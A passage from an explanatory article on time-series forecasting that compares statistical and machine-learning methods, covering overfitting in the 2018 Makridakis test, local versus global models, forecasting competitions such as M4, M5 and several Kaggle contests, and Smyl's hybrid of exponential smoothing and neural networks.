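| Simple exponential smoothing | 9.17 | 10.85 | 13.77 | 11.26 | 0.97 |
| ARIMA | 8.93 | 11.08 | 13.84 | 11.28 | 0.89 |
| Bayesian network, iterative | 9.39 | 12.08 | 14.80 | 12.09 | 0.93 |
| Perceptron, iterative | 9.53 | 12.34 | 15.00 | 12.29 | 0.96 |
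| Perceptron, 18 networks | 9.53 | 12.69 | 16.08 | 12.77 | 1.01 |
| Naive 2 | 10.78 | 12.46 | 15.08 | 12.77 | 1.05 |
| Perceptron, 18 outputs | 10.72 | 13.55 | 16.20 | 13.49 | 1.08 |

The best neural network trailed Theta by 1.2 points on average, close to the 1.1-point gap for the M3's neural network.

The results were closer on MASE, with the Bayesian network scoring 0.93, better than simple exponential smoothing at 0.97 and slightly better than Holt's method. The claim in the paper's abstract that statistical methods dominated on both measures and at every horizon is therefore too strong.

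The difference in computing time was also less one-sided than the abstract suggests. Training 18 perceptrons per series took about 4,000 times as long as the naive forecast, while Theta took 1.7 times as long. In the one-month test, however, five of the ten machine-learning methods ran faster than both ARIMA and ETS, which try many models before choosing one.

### Did the machine-learning methods overfit?

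Makridakis and colleagues checked for overfitting by measuring each method's fit error, which is the mean squared error on the training data divided by the square of the series' average level. The perceptron had a lower fit error than ARIMA (2.11% against 2.59%) but a higher forecast error (8.39% against 7.19%). RBF, CART and the LSTM had even lower fit errors than the perceptron and even higher forecast errors. Makridakis and colleagues concluded that the methods were probably treating some of the noise as pattern. They suggested that ARIMA avoided this because the AIC penalises each extra term.

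Comparing the perceptron with ARIMA exaggerates the contrast, because ARIMA had the worst fit of any statistical method except Naive 2. The perceptron's fit was only 0.19 points better than that of ETS, but its forecasts were still 1.27 points worse.

Nearest-neighbour regression doesn't match the pattern. It had the highest fit error of the ten methods, 3.30%, and the second-worst forecasts. Since it also fit the past data poorly, its inaccurate forecasts have some cause other than overfitting, perhaps that a short series contains few past situations that closely resemble the present one.

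Overfitting also doesn't easily explain the simple recurrent network's errors. Makridakis and colleagues gave the network three inputs and made all its nodes linear, so its forecast was a weighted sum of three observations plus a constant. It therefore had only four effective coefficients, however many weights it contained, and four coefficients can't fit much of the noise in 60 or more observations. Yet its sMAPE was more than two points above ARIMA's. Its MASE was the second best of the ten, which suggests that large percentage errors on some series caused much of its high sMAPE.

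Comparing fit across different methods can't separate overfitting from such faults. A cleaner test would train one network for longer and longer and check whether its forecasts got worse as its fit improved. Makridakis and colleagues averaged the forecasts of 100 perceptrons with different starting weights, but this barely improved accuracy. Averaging removes the variation from starting weights, but all 100 networks had learned from the same short series and could have fitted the same noise.

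They were also puzzled that the machine-learning methods did not at least match ARIMA, and wrote that "Clearly, if there was any form of learning," these methods should have been more accurate. The statisticians of 1979 had made much the same argument for ARIMA over exponential smoothing, and both arguments leave out variance.

### 78 weights and at most 103 examples

The size of the perceptron shows how large that variance could be. Validation on the training data chose between one and five inputs, the most recent observations. With N inputs, the network had 2N + 1 units in its middle layer. Each of these units has N weights and a constant, and the output has one weight per unit and a constant of its own:

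number of weights = (2N + 1)(N + 1) + (2N + 2)

One input gives 10 weights, three give 36, and five give 66 + 12 = 78.

The series were 81 to 126 months long, according to Makridakis and colleagues. Holding back 18 months leaves 63 to 108, the range Ahmed and colleagues also give. Each training example for the largest network consists of five consecutive months and the month that followed, so the first five months can't be targets, which leaves 58 to 103 examples. On any series shorter than 101 months, the largest network had more weights than examples.

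*Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, the 2022 follow-up by Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, describes the same series as having more than 80 observations for training alone. If so, there were 76 to 121 examples, still very few for 78 weights.

Unlike the polynomial in the first section, the perceptrons did not fit the past perfectly. Training stopped after at most 500 iterations, and validation could result in a smaller network. The perceptrons therefore had more than enough weights to overfit, but the weight count doesn't measure how much they did.

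Forecasting 18 months ahead directly made the problem worse. With 18 outputs, a network with five inputs and eleven middle units has 66 + 18 × 12 = 282 weights. It also has fewer examples to train on, because each one needs 18 known months after its inputs. This version had the highest error in the 18-month test.

### Was the comparison fair?

Makridakis and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rule for when to stop training the perceptron, apart from the cap of 500 iterations. They did not use early stopping, which would have meant setting aside part of an already short series. Their rule for the middle layer also prevented the perceptron from becoming a plain linear model. Ahmed and colleagues had allowed that, and thought it explained part of their network's success. But the best score in Ahmed's study, 8.34%, was almost the same as the 8.39% in the 2018 test, so this restriction probably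 didn't determine the result.

A commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog objected that the statistical methods had been picked for their success in the M3 and then tested on M3 series. That selection does favour them, but simple exponential smoothing and Holt's method had finished behind the neural network in the M3, and both still beat all ten machine-learning methods in the one-month test. The commenter also complained about default settings and about neural-network software that seemed to date from 1995.

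Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022), in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods*, objected to dividing methods into "statistical" and "machine learning". In practice, they argued, "statistical" meant variants of exponential smoothing and ARIMA, and "machine learning" meant nearly everything else. The usual definition, that statistical methods are linear and machine-learning methods are not, also fails, because damped-trend smoothing is nonlinear and some support vector regression is linear. They thought it more useful to ask whether a method estimates its parameters from one series or from many. All the methods in the 2018 test learned from one series at a time, and they wrote that only models with few free parameters can typically be fitted reliably that way.

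They also rejected the 2018 paper's statement that machine-learning researchers had left uncertainty out of their research, citing textbooks and forecasting networks that work with whole probability distributions. Most of these critics had a stake in the argument because they worked at Amazon, which had developed such networks, but readers can easily check the textbooks.

### Does the ranking change with longer series?

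Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, tested whether short series explained the result. They took 90 series from fields such as health care, physics and economics, and cut each to 1,000 observations. They trained five statistical and five machine-learning methods on the first 18 observations of each series and forecast the next one. They then added one observation to the training data and forecast again, repeating this until the series ended. Each series supplied both short and long training sets, so differences between kinds of data could not explain any effect of training length.

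With up to 144 observations, the statistical methods ranked better on average, which agrees with the 2018 study. With more data, the machine-learning methods overtook them for forecasts one step ahead. For forecasts 18 steps ahead, the machine-learning methods only matched the statistical ones, and ARIMA was the best single method overall.

The machine-learning methods had only a small advantage, even when forecasting one step ahead. Over the whole run, their average rank was 5.38 out of ten, compared with 5.46 for the statistical methods excluding the seasonal naive forecast. Cerqueira and colleagues tested no neural networks, so their result doesn't show how much data a perceptron would need. One of their five machine-learning methods was a form of linear regression.

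They advised machine-learning forecasters to start by collecting as much data as possible. A shop that records monthly figures would need 83 years to collect 1,000 observations. With daily figures it would need less than three years, but daily figures are noisier, and a product may not stay on sale that long.

Makridakis and colleagues returned to the 1,045 series in 2022. Critics had accused them of ignoring deep learning, and they replied that no mature forecasting software for it had been publicly available in early 2017. This time they trained networks on many series together. A multilayer perceptron trained this way averaged an sMAPE of 11.51% over 18 months, compared with 12.29% for the earlier one. The new network was also larger and more carefully tuned, so the shared training may not account for the whole improvement.

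ETS still beat it, at 11.17%. But the median forecast of 200 networks of four types scored 10.41%, better than a combination of ARIMA and ETS, which scored 10.97%. The networks were less accurate for the first three months and more accurate after that. They took about two weeks of computing time, not counting the tuning, while the statistical combination took 78 minutes. The individual series were no longer than those in the 2018 test, so length alone can't explain why the neural networks did so badly in that test.

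## How can one model trained on thousands of series overfit less than many small ones?

The largest perceptron in the 2018 test was trained on one series at a time, so it had at most 103 training examples for its 78 weights. If the same network had been trained on all 1,045 series together, it would have had at least 60,000 examples. But the extra examples would have come from other series, which may follow different patterns. Pooling the series improves the forecasts only if it reduces the error from variance by more than it increases the error from bias.

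### Local and global models

Forecasters fit a local model to a single series. They fit a global model to many series together, which the M5's organisers call cross-learning. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, writes the local parameters as θ_i, with a separate set for each series i, and the global parameters as Θ, with one set for all the series. A shop with 1,000 products can fit 1,000 local models or one global model.

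Once trained, a global model still forecasts each product from that product's own past. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) points out that at this stage it is indistinguishable from a local model. It is not a multivariate model, which might use today's coffee sales to forecast tomorrow's milk sales.

### From many series to one table

Suppose that over six months a shop sold 102, 97, 101, 99, 104 and 97 packets of coffee, and 8, 12, 10, 9, 11 and 10 jars of cinnamon. To train a global model, the forecaster first puts the two series on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its mean. Otherwise the errors on coffee could outweigh those on cinnamon just because coffee sells more. The forecaster then cuts each series into windows, each containing two months and the month that followed, and stacks all the windows in one table.

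| Product | Two months earlier | One month earlier | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1.02 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Coffee | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Coffee | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Coffee | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Cinnamon | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Cinnamon | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Cinnamon | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Cinnamon | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

The last step is to fit one function that predicts the target from the two earlier values. The function can be a weighted sum, a neural network or a set of regression trees. To forecast coffee for the seventh month, the forecaster enters 1.04 and 0.97 and multiplies the result by 100. For cinnamon, the forecaster enters 1.10 and 1.00 into the same function and multiplies the result by 10. For months further ahead, the forecaster can use the iterative approach from the 2018 test.

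*Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2021) is the main theoretical work on this approach. Montero-Manso and Hyndman divided each series by the denominator of MASE instead of by the series' mean, so that a model with a small absolute error in the table also has a small MASE. Scaling removes a series' level, which can be informative. For example, the share of time that cars occupy a highway lane can't exceed 1, but the rescaled values alone don't show how close a lane is to that limit. In their tests with a neural network, scaling lowered the MASE by about 5% on average but raised the unscaled absolute error by 2%. Giving the network each series' scale as an extra input eliminated the increase in absolute error.

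### What pooling does to variance and bias

Pooling can reduce the error that comes from estimating a parameter. In the earlier calculation, φ was the fraction of one month's deviation from average sales that carries over into the next, and estimating it from n months of data added about σ²/n to the expected squared error. If K independent products share the same φ, estimating it from all of them together adds only about σ²/(nK). With 36 months and 1,000 products, the added error falls from 0.028σ² to 0.00003σ².

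But real products differ. Suppose half of the 1,000 products have one value of φ and half have another, and the global model estimates a single φ for all of them.

| True φ in the two halves | Added error, local models | Added error, global model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.028σ² | less than 0.001σ² |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.028σ² | 0.011σ² |
| 0 and 0.6 | 0.028σ² | 0.110σ² |

In the second row the global model is biased for every product but still forecasts better, because its bias adds less error than the variance it avoids. In the third row its bias adds more, so the local models forecast better. Longer series favour the local models by reducing their variance. With 1,000 months of data, that variance would add only 0.001σ² to the expected squared error, and the local models would forecast better in the second row too.

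The global model does worse in the third row because it uses one coefficient for two kinds of product. A larger global model could tell the two kinds apart from their histories, since good months tend to follow good months only where φ is 0.6. It could then forecast each kind differently.

### A global model can match any set of local forecasts

Montero-Manso and Hyndman proved that for any local method applied to a finite set of series, there is a single function that gives the same forecasts, even if the series don't resemble one another. If all the histories are different, a table that lists each complete history beside its local forecast is such a function. If two series have identical histories, the local method must give both the same forecast, so the table still contains no contradiction.

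The result requires each series' own past as input. Suppose a shop forecasts sales of ice cream and umbrellas from the temperature alone. On a 30-degree day the input is the same for both products, so no single function of temperature can give the different forecasts they need. If each product's past sales are also inputs, the inputs differ and one function can give both forecasts.

The proof also requires the function to use the whole history. Two products may have had the same sales in the past three months but different sales before that. Their local models can give different forecasts for next month, while a global model that uses only those three months has to give both the same forecast. Global models therefore often need to use more of each series' history than local ones do.

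The theorem establishes only that a suitable function exists. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Godahewa, Bandara and colleagues, 2020) notes that the proof provides no way to construct a useful global model. The table of histories isn't a useful one, since it copies the local forecasts along with any overfitting in them. But the theorem does remove the objection that sharing parameters must limit what global models can forecast.

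### A bound on overfitting

Montero-Manso and Hyndman then compared how far local and global methods can overfit. Let E_in be a method's average error on the training data and E_out its expected error on new data, with all errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E_out < E_in + √[(ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2NK)]

K is the number of series, N is the effective number of observations in each, and C is the number of choices available to the method. A global method chooses one function for all the series, so C is the number of functions in its class. A local method chooses a function for each series, so C is the product of the sizes of the local classes. With three candidate functions per series, C is 3^K.

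The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For one function chosen in advance, the probability that its average error over NK independent observations differs from its expected error by more than t is at most 2 × exp(−2NKt²). A method that picks the best of C functions has C chances to find one that fits by luck, so we multiply this limit by C. Setting the result equal to δ and solving for t gives the square root in the bound.

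If each local model is one of H possible functions, ln C is K × ln H. This K cancels the K in the denominator, so the gap stays near √(ln H / 2N) however many series there are. For a global method, ln C stays fixed as K grows, so the gap shrinks towards zero.

Suppose there are 1,000 series with 100 effective observations each, and δ is 0.05. If each local model is chosen from 1,000 functions, the bound on the gap is 0.19. For a global model chosen from the same 1,000 functions, the bound is 0.007. Even if the global model is chosen from 10^100 functions, the bound is only 0.03. A global model can therefore be far more flexible than any one local model and still have a tighter bound.

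The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the series are independent of one another and that the forecaster fixes the set of candidate functions before looking at the data. Successive observations within a series are rarely independent, so N is smaller than the length of the series, but the reduction is the same for both methods and doesn't need to be calculated. Independence between series is harder to defend in retail. Products in one shop share weather, holidays and customers, so 1,000 of them may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent series.

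A smaller bound also doesn't guarantee better forecasts. It limits only the gap between the two errors, and E_in may be higher for the global model because one function has to fit every series. For a single series, the bound favours the local method if both methods have the same candidate functions, since the local method can pick whichever fits that series best. The global method's advantage applies to the average over all the series. Montero-Manso and Hyndman call their comparison of bounds a heuristic and tested it on data.

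### Fourteen coefficients for 24,000 series

The quarterly part of the M4 competition, the 2018 successor to the M3, contains 24,000 series. Montero-Manso and Hyndman fitted one linear autoregression to all of them, a model that forecasts the next quarter as a weighted sum of the previous 14. It had a lower MASE than Theta, the winner of the M3. The version of Theta they used has three parameters per series: α, a starting level and a slope. Three parameters for each of 24,000 series make 72,000, about 5,000 times as many as the 14 coefficients of the global model. (This count leaves out the factor used to scale each series, which the forecaster calculates directly and does not adjust to improve the fit.)

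A computer stores each parameter as one of about 2^64 values, so each parameter adds 44.4 to ln C. With these totals, an N of 36 and a δ of 0.05, the bound on the gap is 0.019 for the global model and 1.36 for the local ones. Errors on this scale cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1.36 does not exclude any possible gap. The bound is too loose to predict how much a small local model will overfit.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman measured overfitting directly on the M1, M3, M4 and tourism data by comparing each method's error on the training data with its error one step ahead on new data. Exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta tended to fit the training data better than the global models, but their errors grew more on new data. Even a global neural network with thousands of parameters had a smaller gap than these local methods. In the 2018 test, by contrast, the neural networks had fit the training data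 closely but forecast poorly.

The same approach works on the 617 monthly series of the original M competition. One autoregression with 25 coefficients beat ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta, although automatically selected ARIMA models needed about 1,600 parameters in total for these series. The global model's error fell by almost 30% when it used the previous 13 months instead of 12, probably in part because it could then forecast this December by adding the change in sales between last November and last December to this November's figure. A local model would have to learn such a rule from a few years of one product's data.

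Longer memories made the global model more accurate in most of the datasets. However, Montero-Manso and Hyndman plotted the test error for every memory length, whereas a forecaster has to choose one before the results are known. They report that a polynomial autoregression would have placed second in the yearly part of the M4, but an entrant might have chosen a different length and placed lower.

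### Cash machines and supermarket products

The NN5 competition data consist of two years of daily withdrawals from 111 cash machines in England. According to the competition's website, the series might contain overlapping seasonal patterns, local trends and sudden breaks "requiring an individual modeling approach for each time series". The global linear model still beat all three local methods in the comparison, and improved steadily as its memory grew.

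The Dominick data come from a supermarket chain and contain more than 100,000 series, each the weekly profit from one product. The global model again beat the local methods by a wide margin, but only with a very short memory, and longer memories made its forecasts worse. The same happened with monthly sales of car parts. Both datasets are intermittent, meaning that many periods have no sales, but Montero-Manso and Hyndman say they have no good explanation for the pattern.

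### When a global model is too simple or too large

Pooling reduces variance so much that underfitting can become the bigger problem. On the M3 monthly data, the global linear model kept improving as its memory grew to the length of the shortest series, but it was still less accurate than the local methods. A cubic polynomial and a neural network both did better than the linear model, and the network came close to the local methods. Extra flexibility doesn't always help, though, since regression trees did worse than the linear model.

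The problem was worse when Montero-Manso and Hyndman pooled all 100,000 M4 series, from hourly to yearly, and gave the global models only 12 past values. The table shows the one-step-ahead errors.

| Method | MASE |
|---|---|
| Global neural network with extra features | 0.760 |
| ARIMA, local | 0.762 |
| One neural network per frequency | 0.763 |
| Exponential smoothing, local | 0.764 |
| Theta, local | 0.775 |
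| Global neural network | 0.815 |
| One linear model per frequency | 0.856 |
| Global linear model | 0.928 |

The extra features included each series' frequency. Without them, a network has to infer from 12 values whether the data are hourly or yearly. The best global model beat ARIMA by only 0.3%, so pooling such a mixed collection gave almost no advantage over a good local method.

Dividing the series into groups is another way to make a global approach more flexible. Montero-Manso and Hyndman split the 48,000 monthly M4 series at random into ten groups and fitted one linear model to each group. The ten models were more accurate than a single model for all the series. The series within each random group were no more alike than those in the full set, so the improvement must have come from the additional coefficients.

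A global model can also be too large for its data. On 767 series of monthly patient counts, the linear model's error rose sharply when its memory was very long. Each extra month of memory adds a coefficient and removes one training window from every series. The linear model did not beat every local method on two small, varied datasets, one with 107 economic indicators and one with 72 mostly simulated series. But the global model won on sets of 56, 66 and 111 series, so a small number of series isn't always a problem.

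### Simulated series with known patterns

With real data, nobody knows how similar the underlying processes are, so *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara, 2020) used series simulated from known processes. In one experiment, each value depended on the previous three values plus noise, and the models forecast three steps ahead. The series in a dataset either all had the same coefficients or each had its own. The table shows the average sMAPE over 1,000 datasets of 100 series each. The columns contain different data, so only figures within a column are comparable.

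| Model | Same coefficients, 18 observations | Same coefficients, 180 observations | Different coefficients, 180 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local linear, 2 past values | 18.79 | 21.17 | 19.93 |
| Local linear, 3 past values | 19.53 | 21.22 | 19.95 |
| Local linear, 10 past values | 32.92 | 21.63 | 20.34 |
| Global linear, 3 past values | 17.71 | 21.07 | 21.72 |
| Global recurrent network, 3 past values | 18.12 | 21.37 | 21.78 |
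| Global recurrent network, 10 past values | – | 21.22 | 20.88 |
| Global LightGBM, 3 past values | 19.25 | 23.07 | 23.29 |
| Global LightGBM, 10 past values | – | 21.72 | 21.85 |

LightGBM is software for gradient boosting, in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

In the first column, the local model with ten past values overfits badly. Even the local model with three, which has the right form, does worse than the one with two, because 18 observations are too few to estimate the third coefficient well. The global linear model avoids this problem by estimating its coefficients from all 100 series. With 180 observations per series, its advantage almost disappears.

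In the third column, where the series are long and unrelated, the local models are the most accurate. Among the global models, the recurrent network with ten past values comes closest to them. The global linear model is no more accurate with ten past values than with three, probably because it applies the same weights to every series. On shorter series with different coefficients, both recurrent networks are more accurate than the local model with ten past values.

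Hewamalage and colleagues also found that global models were usually about as accurate when trained on many short series as on one long series with the same total number of observations. A shop with enough products that behave alike can therefore combine their sales histories instead of waiting 83 years to collect 1,000 monthly observations of one product.

Flexible global models did better on more complicated patterns. In an experiment with the Mackey-Glass equation, LightGBM's sMAPE was 0.45% on 100 similar series of 240 observations, against 7.99% for local linear models. But these series contained little of the noise that makes sales hard to forecast. The simulations also had no prices, promotions or holidays, so they are better evidence of how pooling works than of how much a retailer would gain from it.

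### Grouping similar series

If pooling unrelated series causes bias and fitting each series alone causes variance, one compromise is to train a global model for each group of similar series. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jennifer Hill had argued similarly for partial pooling in the social sciences. Godahewa and colleagues tested several ways to do this on eight datasets. Because any one grouping may put a series with dissimilar ones, they repeated the grouping with each number of clusters from two to seven and averaged the six resulting forecasts. The table gives sMAPE for three of the datasets.

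| Method | M3 monthly | M4 monthly | Wikipedia page visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, local | 14.14 | 13.53 | 52.54 |
| ARIMA, local | 14.25 | 13.08 | 47.96 |
| Global linear model | 14.36 | 13.77 | 131.90 |
| Linear models, random groups | 14.27 | 13.73 | 128.56 |
| Linear models, similar groups | 14.04 | 12.87 | 103.37 |
| Global recurrent network | 14.82 | 14.21 | 46.52 |
| Recurrent networks, similar groups | 14.14 | 13.48 | 46.99 |
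| Average of global network, exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 13.54 | 12.73 | 48.07 |

On the M3 and M4 data, a single global model, whether linear or a neural network, was less accurate than both local methods. Grouping the series at random barely helped, less than Montero-Manso and Hyndman had found. Grouping them by similarity lowered the linear model's error on the M4 by 0.9 points. Grouping did not help the network on the Wikipedia data, where most series behave alike. The linear model failed completely on that data, although the network learned from the same series. Similar series therefore don't guarantee that every global model will work.

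Averaging the global network with the two local methods gave the lowest errors in the table for the M3 and M4. But the study compared 47 methods, and the best of so many will look somewhat better on the test data than on new data.

Forecasters can also group windows of data instead of whole series. *SETAR-Tree* (Godahewa, Webb and colleagues, 2022) uses a decision tree that splits the windows by a past value, such as last month's sales, and fits a separate global linear model at the end of each branch. One product can then have different models for busy and quiet months. *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) groups series by how well a shared model forecasts them on held-back data instead of by how similar they look. It includes a fallback for cases where specialised models would make the forecasts worse.

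### One model, 3,049 models or 42,686 models

Most of these comparisons change the type of model along with the amount of pooling. Zhao and Abolghasemi (2024), in *Local vs. Global Models for Hierarchical Forecasting*, kept the type of model the same. For each of the 3,049 Walmart products in the M5 data, they formed 14 series: total sales, sales in each of three states and sales in each of ten stores. They then trained LightGBM with the same settings in three ways, with one model per series, one per product and one for all the series together. The table shows the MASE over the final 28 days.

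| LightGBM models | Total sales | State sales | Store sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42,686, one per series | 1.330 | 0.968 | 0.865 |
| 3,049, one per product | 1.160 | 0.812 | 0.824 |
| 1, for all series | 0.773 | 0.806 | 0.907 |

Full pooling cut the error on total sales by about 40%, but its store forecasts were worse than those of the local models. The models that pooled each product's 14 series gave the best store forecasts. The paper's conclusion that global models are more accurate at every level is therefore true only if the forecaster chooses the right amount of pooling for each level.

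The shared settings may have put the single model at a disadvantage. It had about 80 million rows of training data, so by Montero-Manso and Hyndman's reasoning it could have been much more complex than a model trained on fewer than 2,000 rows. Zhao and Abolghasemi also noticed that the single model seemed sensitive to large values. If its training gave more weight to errors on large sales figures, that would help explain why it did well on totals and badly on individual stores.

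## Had models trained across series won competitions before the M5?

Models trained across series had been winning contests since 2014, mostly on Kaggle, a website where companies offer prizes for the best predictions from their data. Academic forecasters largely overlooked these contests. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2021) reviewed six of them, using forum posts in which leading entrants explained their methods, and compared their data with data from the M3 and M4.

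### Six contests on Kaggle

| Contest | What entrants forecast | Series | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart Store Sales, 2014 | Weekly sales by department | 3,331 | Patterns shared across stores, then exponential smoothing and ARIMA for each series |
| Walmart Stormy Weather, 2015 | Daily unit sales around storms | 255 | A smooth curve for each series, plus one linear regression for all of them |
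| Rossmann, 2015 | Daily sales by store | 1,115 | Gradient-boosted trees |
| Wikipedia, 2017 | Daily page views | about 145,000 | Recurrent neural networks |
| Corporación Favorita, 2018 | Daily unit sales by product and store | about 210,000 | Gradient-boosted trees and neural networks |
| Recruit Restaurant, 2018 | Daily visitors by restaurant | 821 | Gradient-boosted trees and neural networks |

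All six winners combined several models, and all six used information from many series at once. The winners of the two Walmart contests still relied heavily on local models, which are fitted to one series at a time. The 2014 winner grouped each department's sales series from all the stores, extracted the few patterns that explained most of the variation, and rebuilt each store's series from those patterns alone. This removed much of the noise before forecasting with exponential smoothing. Elaborate methods improved accuracy only slightly in that contest. The third-place entry averaged the two closest weeks of the previous year and adjusted the result for growth and warm days, and its error was only 4% higher than the winner's.

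Machine learning became dominant with the Rossmann contest. The winner used XGBoost, then a new program for gradient boosting, and gave it moving averages of past sales, averages for particular weekdays and promotion periods, and counts of the days before and after each holiday. XGBoost's decision trees can't extrapolate a trend, so the winner used a linear regression to correct for the trend.

The Favorita contest was the most similar to the M5. Entrants had 55 months of data from an Ecuadorian grocery chain and had to forecast 16 days ahead. The winner trained a separate LightGBM model for each of the 16 days, did the same with a neural network, and averaged their forecasts with those of two other models. These models used only the latest one, three or five months of data, because this gave better forecasts on held-back data. With 210,000 series, even one month gave a global model more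 than six million observations.

The test period in the Recruit contest included Golden Week, a run of Japanese holidays that occurred only once in the training data. Some entrants relabelled each holiday as a Saturday, the day before it as a Friday and the day after as a Monday, so that the models could apply patterns from ordinary weekends. This generally improved the forecasts considerably, although the winning team did not use it.

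### Noisier data, but better results for complex models

About 95% of the series in the M3 and M4 are monthly, quarterly or yearly, and the organisers excluded series with periods of no sales. The Kaggle series are daily or weekly, and in four of the six contests more than 98% of the series contain some zeros. The Kaggle series also have weaker trends and higher entropy, so they are closer to pure noise and harder to forecast.

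Complex models won four contests in a row on these noisier series, although the organisers of the first M competition had suggested that sophisticated methods help less as data become more random. Bojer and Meldgaard attribute these wins to the extra information that came with the data. Entrants knew which store, product family or region each series belonged to, and they knew promotions, holidays and reservations in advance. Weather and economic figures helped little, even when entrants had the actual values for the forecast period.

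But the contests that machine learning won were also the latest ones. XGBoost did not exist during the 2014 contest and was new in early 2015, so we can't use these six contests to separate the effect of the data from that of better software.

The size of the improvement depends on the comparison. Bojer and Meldgaard used the naive and seasonal naive forecasts as benchmarks because these still work when data are missing. The better of the two had an error 36% to 291% higher than the winner's. Stronger traditional methods came much closer. Entries based on Kalman filters, which update an estimate of a series' level with each new observation, finished about 6% behind the winner in the Wikipedia contest and 2.4% in the Recruit contest. In the Rossmann contest, the winner beat an entry that combined ARIMA, exponential smoothing and XGBoost by 11%.

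### Why forecasting researchers overlooked Kaggle

Companies ran these contests to solve business problems, and entrants didn't have to explain why their methods worked. Many in the top 25 never described their methods at all. The companies kept the test data private, so researchers couldn't recalculate the scores with a standard measure such as MASE or test whether the differences between them were significant. Bojer and Meldgaard left two earlier Kaggle contests, on tourism and energy, out of their review because those had academic organisers who published the results in journals.

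The format also seemed to invite overfitting. Entrants could submit forecasts repeatedly and see their scores on part of the test data on a public leaderboard, so they could keep whatever happened to score well. Kaggle therefore based the final ranking on data that entrants had never been scored on. Most leading entrants chose inputs and settings by testing them on the last part of the training data, which they held back and which was as long as the forecast horizon. Bojer and Meldgaard were surprised that reusing the same held-back data so many times did not cause substantial overfitting. They suggest that the leaderboard acted as a second check, since a model that did well on the held-back data but badly on the leaderboard had probably overfitted.

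### Nine predictions about the M5

Bojer and Meldgaard ended with nine predictions about the M5, in a manuscript dated two weeks before that competition closed in June 2020.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The data will resemble Favorita's, with more noise and less trend than in earlier M competitions | Broadly true; most product series contain many days without sales |
| The winner will train across series, and global or hybrid models will dominate local ones | True |
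| Information on stores and product groups will widen the gap between global and local models | The gap widened, but the cause is uncertain |
| Gradient-boosted trees and neural networks will both beat the standard benchmarks | True |
| Entrants will adapt both to predict uncertainty, for example by training them on quantiles | True of the uncertainty track's winner |
| Ensembles will take the top places, probably mixing trees and neural networks | Half true; the accuracy winner averaged only LightGBM models |
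| Top entrants will use held-back data or time series cross-validation | True |
| Prices, promotions, holidays and events will improve accuracy | True according to the organisers |
| Entrants will develop innovative ways to use the hierarchy of products and stores | Mostly false; the accuracy winner simply added up product forecasts |

The prediction that ensembles would win again was fairly safe, because combinations of methods had done well in every M competition that tested them. It was riskier to predict that trees and neural networks would beat the standard benchmarks, since such models had just done badly in the M4.

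### The M4 competition

The M4 ran from January to May 2018. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that it tested 61 methods on 100,000 series. Entrants received only the numbers and a broad category for each series, such as finance or industry, without dates, prices or product groups. The score, called the overall weighted average (OWA), divides a method's sMAPE and MASE by those of Naive 2 and averages the two ratios, so Naive 2 scores 1 and lower is better. The main benchmark, Comb, averaged three exponential smoothing methods and scored 0.898.

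Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a score of 0.821, which was 8.6% better than Comb, or 9.4% better by sMAPE alone. Pablo Montero-Manso and three colleagues came second with 0.838, 6.7% better than Comb. The organisers had predicted that simple methods would come close to the best. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, the top two methods were also the first the organisers knew of whose 95% prediction intervals did not considerably understate the uncertainty.

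### Smyl's hybrid of smoothing and a neural network

Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, gave each series its own smoothing parameters and trained one network across many series. For monthly data, two formulas track the level L and the seasonal factor S:

L_t = α × Y_t / S_t + (1 − α) × L_{t−1}

S_{t+12} = β × Y_t / L_t + (1 − β) × S_t

Each monthly series has its own α, β and 12 starting seasonal factors. The formulas contain no trend, because the network predicts it. Before the recent observations enter the network, the program divides them by the latest level and by their seasonal factors, then takes logarithms. This puts all the series on a common scale.

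The network, a version of the LSTM, outputs one number N_h for each month ahead. The program reverses the earlier steps to get the forecast:

F_{t+h} = exp(N_h) × L_t × S_{t+h}

Suppose a product's level is 200, its December factor is 1.3, and the network's output for December is 0.05. Smoothing alone would give 200 × 1.3 = 260. The network multiplies this by exp(0.05), or 1.051, which raises the forecast to 273.

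The program adjusts the smoothing parameters and the network's weights together to reduce the forecast error. Smyl thought this was one of the main reasons for the method's success. In the 2018 test, by contrast, the researchers removed trend and seasonality before training the networks.

Several parts of the method were meant to limit overfitting. A penalty kept the level smooth so that the network would fit the trend rather than accidental seasonal patterns. Smyl thought the method might not have won without this penalty. Early stopping set the length of training, and the final forecast averaged several independently trained models. Even so, Smyl thought the choice of network designs was probably overfitted to the tests on past data.

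The hybrid did less well against its rivals on daily series, the kind the M5 would use. Its MASE on yearly series was 2.98, against 3.06 for the runner-up and 3.13 for the third-place entry, according to *FFORMPP* (2019). On daily series it scored 3.45, against 3.34 and 2.64, and it was also the worst of the three on weekly and hourly data. Smyl had concentrated on yearly, quarterly and monthly series, which made up 95% of the competition, but later work confirmed the weakness on daily and weekly data. Letting the smoothing parameters change faster during training made the method as accurate as the best benchmarks on those series.

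### Learning how to combine forecasts

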